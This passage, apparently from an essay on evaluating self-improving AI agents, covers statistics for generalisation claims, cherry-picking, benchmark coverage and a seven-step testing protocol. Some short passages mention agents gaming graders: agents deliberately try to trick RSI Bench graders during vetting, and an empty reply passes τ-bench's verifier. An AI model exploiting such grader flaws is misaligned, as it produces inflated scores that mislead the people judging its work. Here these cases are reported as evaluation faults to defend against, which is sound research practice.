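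The formula also assumes that results follow a bell curve, and three results are too few to check this. Gains on GPU kernels, for example, often include many small improvements and a few enormous ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on the bell curve for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and a comparison across domains rarely has even 30 data points.

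### Counting wins

Counting how many domains improved, and ignoring the size of the gains, avoids the assumption that gains follow a bell curve. If a system improves a share p of all domains, the chance that it improves every one of n randomly chosen domains is pⁿ. If p were below 37%, three wins out of three would happen less than 5% of the time, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, then, three straight wins show only that the system improves at least 37% of such domains, which could be fewer than half.

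Engineers use the same calculation to decide how many parts to test when they expect none to fail. *reliability and confidence for pass fail data* (2021), a blog post on such tests, gives the formula as

n = log(1 − confidence) / log(reliability)

where reliability is the share p that the engineer wants to demonstrate. Rounding up gives the numbers in the middle column below. The last column shows how many domains researchers need if the system fails in one of them:

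| Claim, at 95% confidence | Domains needed with no failures | Domains needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Improves at least 50% of domains | 5 | 8 |
| Improves at least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Improves at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Improves at least 95% | 59 | 93 |

A gain also has to be distinguishable from noise to count as a win. With 100 cases and s_i at 45, the gain measured in one domain has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a rise of two or three points could easily be noise. If any rise counted as a win, a system with no effect would appear to win about half the time.

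### Reporting a chosen few tasks

This arithmetic fails if researchers try many tasks and report only the ones that went well. If a system wins on half of all tasks, developers who test it on three tasks will see three wins only 12.5% of the time. If they test it on ten, they will have at least three wins to report 94.5% of the time, because only 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of wins and losses contain fewer than three wins. Even a system that wins on 30% of tasks would give them at least three wins in ten tasks 62% of the time. Hebbar and colleagues ran SIA on more tasks than they reported, so readers can't tell which of these calculations applies to its three wins.

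Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, demonstrate the problem with a deliberately silly method. The archive is a collection of datasets for classifying sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats. Their method deletes the first quarter of every sequence and then compares the rest in the standard way. They list 20 datasets on which it beats the standard method. By the formula above, 20 straight wins would show that it improves at least 86% of datasets. But the archive then had 85 datasets, and the method reduced the error rate by at least one point on only 19 of them, or 22%. On one of the others, accuracy fell by 23 points.

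This can happen without any intent to mislead. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) count even a random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets as cherry-picking. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets and tried every possible selection of datasets. By choosing four datasets, the number they say most studies report, they could make six of the methods look like the best and put ten in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of benchmarks can also reverse rankings in other parts of machine learning, and called this *The Benchmark Lottery*.

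Selective reporting is very hard to correct for afterwards. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried a standard method from economics on public tables of benchmark results. Eight of the 13 attempts broke down at an extreme value, and the rest disagreed about whether researchers tend to report results that are better or worse than expected. The remedy has to come earlier, when researchers choose the tasks. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) states that researchers must not let a wish to make a new idea look better influence that choice. Promises alone may not be enough, though. For several years, the archive's keepers gave access only to people who informally pledged to test on all the datasets, and some still reported results for only some of them.

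### Where the assumptions fail

Agent research most obviously violates the assumption that domains are sampled at random. Nobody has a complete list of domains to draw from, and researchers choose benchmarks that already exist, cost little to run and allow comparison with earlier work. Higgins and colleagues point out that it can be enough to have no reason, before seeing the results, to expect larger gains in the tested domains than in the others. SIA's domains don't clearly meet even this weaker condition, because Hebbar and colleagues chose benchmarks that other self-improving systems had already used, and those systems' developers may have favoured tasks that respond well to optimisation.

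Independence fails when domains resemble one another. If the gains in any two of the k domains have a correlation of r, the first term of the variance grows to

(s_d²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 12 domains and r at 0.3, the factor on the right is 4.3, so the 12 domains give about as much information as three independent ones. A suite of 12 benchmarks that all involve writing code could easily have an r this high. Questions within a single benchmark can be correlated too. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent.

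The formula for the average also works only if the gains are on comparable scales. SIA's three headline gains can't be averaged, because one is in points of accuracy, one is a cut in runtime and one is a relative rise. Even points of accuracy aren't fully comparable, since a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of the errors, while a rise from 10% to 20% removes one ninth. Counting wins avoids the problem, but then a gain of one point counts as much as a gain of 30.

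### Can a known mechanism replace a large sample?

A defender of SIA could object that a general claim doesn't always need a random sample of domains. Physicists can measure the charge of the electron in one laboratory and state a value for all electrons, because they have strong reasons to think the charge is the same everywhere. In that case s_d is zero and one careful experiment can be enough. Higgins and colleagues accept this reasoning for physical constants but think it seldom applies in medicine or social science, where the circumstances of each study change the effect.

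Some improvements to agents do have a mechanism of this kind. Suppose a harness loses 20% of the model's replies because it can't parse their format, and 60% of the lost replies are correct. Fixing the fault would add 12 percentage points to the score. In a new domain, an engineer can count the lost replies and predict the gain before running the test. The gain still varies between domains, but the lost replies explain most of the variation.

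To support a broad claim about SIA, a mechanism must work the same way in every domain. Removing it must remove the gain, and it must predict where the gain will be large and where there will be none. Hebbar and colleagues' own explanation suggests that the gains came from changes specific to each task. They describe the harness changes as ordinary software engineering, such as better tools and parsers, but each tool they list serves a single domain: a classifier that re-ranks criminal charges, a parser for GPU compilation errors and a program for trying out MAGIC's settings. They also call what the model learned in training "task-specific and verifier-aligned". The three agents therefore improved for different reasons.

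The three experiments share a loop that tries changes, scores them and builds on the best. As long as the starting version stays among the candidates, the best version can't score lower than it on the search set, so a claim that SIA can raise the score it optimises needs evidence from only a few domains. But the loop doesn't determine how large the rise will be, whether it will hold on new cases or whether it will beat existing methods. Those depend on the quality of the first harness, the faults in the verifier and how often the model succeeds at the start, all of which differ between domains.

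A better theory of these factors would reduce the number of domains needed. If it cut the unexplained spread in gains from 8 points to 3, three domains would give about as precise an average as 21 do without it. But researchers would first have to check its predictions in many domains to know that the remaining spread was only 3 points.

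## How to build a test broad enough for the claim

Even a test with 30 domains is a poor guide to general improvement if most of them involve programming. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American jobs. Management, law, and architecture and engineering are also mostly digital, but together they made up only 2.4% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues think this is because researchers prefer domains where tasks are easy to state and answers are easy to verify. Combining more existing benchmarks would therefore often add more of the same kind of work.

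### Three rules for choosing tasks

Three recent benchmarks each use a different rule for deciding what to cover. *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers the fields where Kan and colleagues expect AI to earn the most. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a Scale AI benchmark organised by area of AI research. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors.

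| | GDPval | GDPx | RSI Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 44 occupations in 9 sectors | 11 domains | 10 areas of AI research |
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 206 | 45 |
| Task writers | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | 14 specialist companies | About 60 AI researchers |
| Score | Share of comparisons in which the agent's work beats or ties with a professional's | Average score, with no partial credit in law and finance | Share of the gap between a baseline and the best possible score that the agent closes |
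| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 12.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 29.7% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Later best result | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | None yet (launched December 2026) |

The later GDPval figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and the later GDPx figure from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The percentages in different columns aren't comparable. On one RSI Bench task, for example, the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that solves 74% has closed (74 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap to a perfect score. A perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, so 29.7% is not the share of AI research that an agent can do.

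Each benchmark also leaves out a lot of work. GDPval excludes manual labour and tasks that depend on talking to people, unwritten knowledge, confidential data or a company's own software. Its prompts give the agent the full context, so it doesn't test whether the agent can work out what a client wants. GDPx deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance, and it has no category for healthcare or education. RSI Bench covers only AI research, and only well-defined problems that need at most 12 hours on one H100 processor. That limit matters most for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, where no model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average.

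GDPx has another weakness as a test of different domains. In nine of its 11 domains, one company supplied all the tasks, according to Kan and colleagues' list of partners. If an agent does badly in one of those domains, the cause could be the domain or the company's way of writing tasks.

### Should money decide the coverage?

Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models are worth their high price. On this view, GDPval includes too many tasks from occupations such as concierge, which qualifies only because it is among the digital occupations with the highest total wages in real estate.

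In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) started from the official US classification of occupations, dropped those whose main work isn't digital, and grouped the rest into 55 fields. They then sorted the tasks from 16 earlier benchmarks into the same fields and found that 13 fields had none.

The choice of weights can change the result. Suppose tuning improves an agent by 20 points in a few lucrative fields and by 2 points everywhere else. If those fields account for 60% of expected AI revenue but only 10% of jobs, the average gain is 12.8 points when weighted by revenue and 3.8 when weighted by jobs.

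The GDPx rule makes sense for tracking the commercial value of the best models, although it relies on a forecast that could be wrong. It is worse for testing general improvement. Developers work hardest on lucrative fields, so agents probably improve faster there than elsewhere, and an average over those fields would overstate the gain in other work. A list like the one from Sun and colleagues is a better starting point. Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by publishing the gain in every domain, so readers can apply their own weights.

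The weights in a composite score are easy to overlook. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a weight of 15% in the company's main index for a test with 91 tasks in four scenarios, and 5% for a test with 100 tasks in ten domains. A gain on the four scenarios alone could therefore raise the index three times as much as an equal gain across the ten domains.

Some evidence links gains on an economically chosen benchmark to greater use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, compared departments of businesses that use ChatGPT. Departments tended to increase their use of the most capable models faster if GDPval scores for their kind of work improved more. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven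 Months* (2026). That explains about 12% of the variation, and with so few departments the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.69. Greater use also doesn't show that the work got better or faster.

Researchers could instead choose tasks by how people spend their time. *APEX-Agents* (2026) surveyed 227 lawyers, management consultants and financial analysts before writing its tasks. Core activities took up 47% of their time, and the rest went on activities such as meetings, administration and learning. An agent that did all the core work instantly but saved no time on the rest would make these professionals only 1.9 times as productive.

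### Checking the tasks

Well-chosen domains don't help if the tasks in them are faulty, and the review by Bean and colleagues suggests that weak benchmarks are common. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined agent benchmarks and turned their common faults into a checklist. It mainly covers whether an agent needs the ability in question to solve the task, and whether the verifier accepts only correct solutions.

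"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" reports that faults in a benchmark's tasks or scoring can make an agent's measured performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. τ-bench, a test of customer service, includes requests that an agent should not carry out. Its verifier counted an empty reply to these requests as a success, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks. On CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, applying the paper's checklist for building benchmarks reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

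In RSI Bench, a submission that changes nothing must be graded invalid, which guards directly against the τ-bench fault. Before a task enters the benchmark, agents try to trick its grader, and the developers fix any flaw this exposes. Two researchers then check that the task is clear and still difficult for the leading models. So far, 45 of the hundreds of proposed tasks have passed.

Selecting difficult tasks helps separate strong models, but it can also create a false gain. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the developers keep only those it failed on the first try. Its initial score on the remaining tasks is zero, but on a second try it will solve about 30% of them without any improvement. To measure a gain, researchers must therefore rerun the old agent on the final set of tasks instead of reusing its scores from the selection stage.

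### A protocol in seven steps

A test of a general claim could work as follows:

1. **Name the population of tasks.** Before seeing any results, the researchers write down what work the claim covers, list its domains and draw the test domains at random. For digital professional work, they could draw from the 55 fields that Sun and colleagues identified. If they can't find a usable verifier for one of the chosen domains, they report it as untested and don't replace it with an easier one.

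2. **Freeze the agent or the method.** A frozen agent keeps the same weights, harness and stored memory throughout. A frozen method keeps the same instructions, models, budget and stopping rule, but it can produce a different agent in each domain.

3. **Keep some whole domains unseen.** The developers can use other domains as much as they like while designing the system. In an unseen domain, a frozen agent starts work without any tuning. A method gets a search set from the new domain and has to build an agent there.

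4. **Hide the test cases.** The system can check its progress on a validation set as often as it likes, but it gets no feedback from the test cases, and only its final version counts. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, enforce this strictly. An agent gets four hours to improve the training code of an AI research project. The researchers then run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not access.

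5. **Treat the baselines equally.** Each baseline gets the same data, computing time, number of scored attempts and effort at tuning. Chi and colleagues give a project's original code the same 12 hours as the agent's version. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, include at least three strong human-designed methods for every task. They rerun these in their own set-up and revise the task if a method does not reproduce its published results.

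6. **Repeat the whole process.** RSI Bench gives each model three independent attempts at every task. To test a method, researchers should repeat the search or training, because rescoring the final agent misses the luck involved in producing it. With the 3.8-point spread that Miyai and colleagues found between searches, averaging three searches would cut the standard error to 2.2 points.

7. **Report everything.** The researchers publish the list of tasks before the test and every result after it, including losses, invalid attempts and tasks they abandoned. RSI Bench keeps negative scores when an agent makes the baseline worse, although it limits them to −100.

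The fourth step also lets researchers measure how much of a gain fails to transfer to new cases. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, agents work on 29 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours each. They see a validation score after every submission but never the hidden test scores. The researchers then calculate the relative gap between the two, much as Younesian and colleagues did for kernels. A gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the test cases may be harder. Comparing the gap before and after tuning would partly solve this, since both versions would face the same cases.

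### Minimum tests for five claims

Not every claim needs the whole protocol. The table gives the smallest test that would reasonably support each claim:

| Claim | Minimum test |
|---|---|
| "A faster kernel for this shape" | Check the kernel's results on fresh inputs of that shape, then time it repeatedly against the best existing kernel on the same machine |
| "Better at kernels" | Run the old and new agents, both frozen, on about 30 unseen kernel tasks of different kinds, and check the kernels on new input shapes and a second processor |
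| "A better agent across domains" | Run the old and new agents, both frozen, in at least 12 domains not used in the tuning, with at least 100 hidden cases in each |
| "A method that improves agents generally" | Run the frozen method at least three times in each of 12 or more unseen domains, and compare it with a simpler method that gets the same data and computing time |
| "More useful at work" | Randomly give workers the old or new agent for their normal work, then compare the quality and the total time, including checking |

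These numbers are rough. If the new agent were no better at kernels than the old one, it would win on 20 or more of 30 tasks less than 5% of the time. Results from twelve domains can support a claim about the average gain, but they don't guarantee a gain in any particular domain.

A claim can also be true when those above it are false. For example, a law firm can benefit from an agent that has improved only at law.

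A small experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues comes close to testing the third claim. They added instructions telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by converting files to images and looking at them. More than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares before the change, and none did afterwards. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate against professionals rose by 5 points. Checking a document's appearance is useful in many occupations, so this gain could well be general. But the researchers wrote the instructions after seeing the model's faults on GDPval, so a test on new occupations would be more convincing.

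### Costs and weaknesses of broad tests

Expert grading takes a lot of time. For GDPval's launch results, OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks, and three experts graded each attempt. The resulting 1,980 comparisons per model, at more than an hour each, would take one person about a year. A test of tuning can take much less time, because experts can compare the old and new agents' work directly. With 300 independent comparisons, the margin of error on the new agent's win rate is about 6 percentage points.

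An automated grader reduces the cost further. OpenAI's grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Despite this small difference, the grader could still be biased in favour of a tuned agent, so developers could use it during development and have experts grade a sample of the final results.

Computing time is harder to avoid. Testing a method and one rival three times each in 12 domains takes 72 complete searches. For machine-learning research, Lyu and colleagues offer a shorter first stage, and a method that fails it doesn't need to be run on their full benchmark. The full benchmark has 140 tasks and takes 704.7 hours on an H100. The first stage uses 30 tasks from all 12 of the benchmark's domains and takes 99.2 hours.

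Such savings are limited when the claim concerns large-scale work. Sample tasks from the OpenRSI Foundation's *OpenRSI Index*, which aims to test agents on realistic model development, need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. The largest needs over 1,700 times the maximum compute for an RSI Bench task, so few groups could afford to repeat it.

Broad tests can also have very few tasks in each domain. The public part of GDPval has five tasks per occupation. If each task gave a single pass or fail, a score near 50% for one occupation would have a margin of error of about 44 points. RSI Bench averages 4.5 tasks per area. Samples this small are acceptable for estimating an average gain across many domains, but not for identifying which domains improved. If one domain seems to have improved or declined sharply, researchers should test it again with many new cases.

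An average can hide serious failures. On the scale that Chi and colleagues use, a project's original training code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, a modest improvement on the original, but 124 of them (43%) ended with a worse result than the original.

Lyu and colleagues combine an agent's scores across the settings within each task using a geometric mean, which makes failures count for more. An agent that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 in three settings has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. This method doesn't work for every benchmark suite. When GDPx launched, almost every model scored zero in law and finance, so a geometric mean over its domains would have given almost every model zero overall. Publishing the result for each domain, with the largest loss stated clearly, avoids this problem.

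Refusals can also distort an average. Kan and colleagues publish a second GDPx ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended) because of safety filters. If a tuned agent refused fewer tasks than the original, its score could rise without it becoming more capable, so a report should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

Developers eventually optimise for public benchmarks. The best GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in about seven months, and the scores alone can't show how much of that rise came from optimising for this kind of task. Sun and colleagues try to limit this problem by publishing only 150 of their 1,490 tasks and regularly replacing the public ones with tasks from the private pool. Since the replacements may be easier or harder, researchers should run the old and new agents on both sets. Even private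 tasks don't stay completely secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it.
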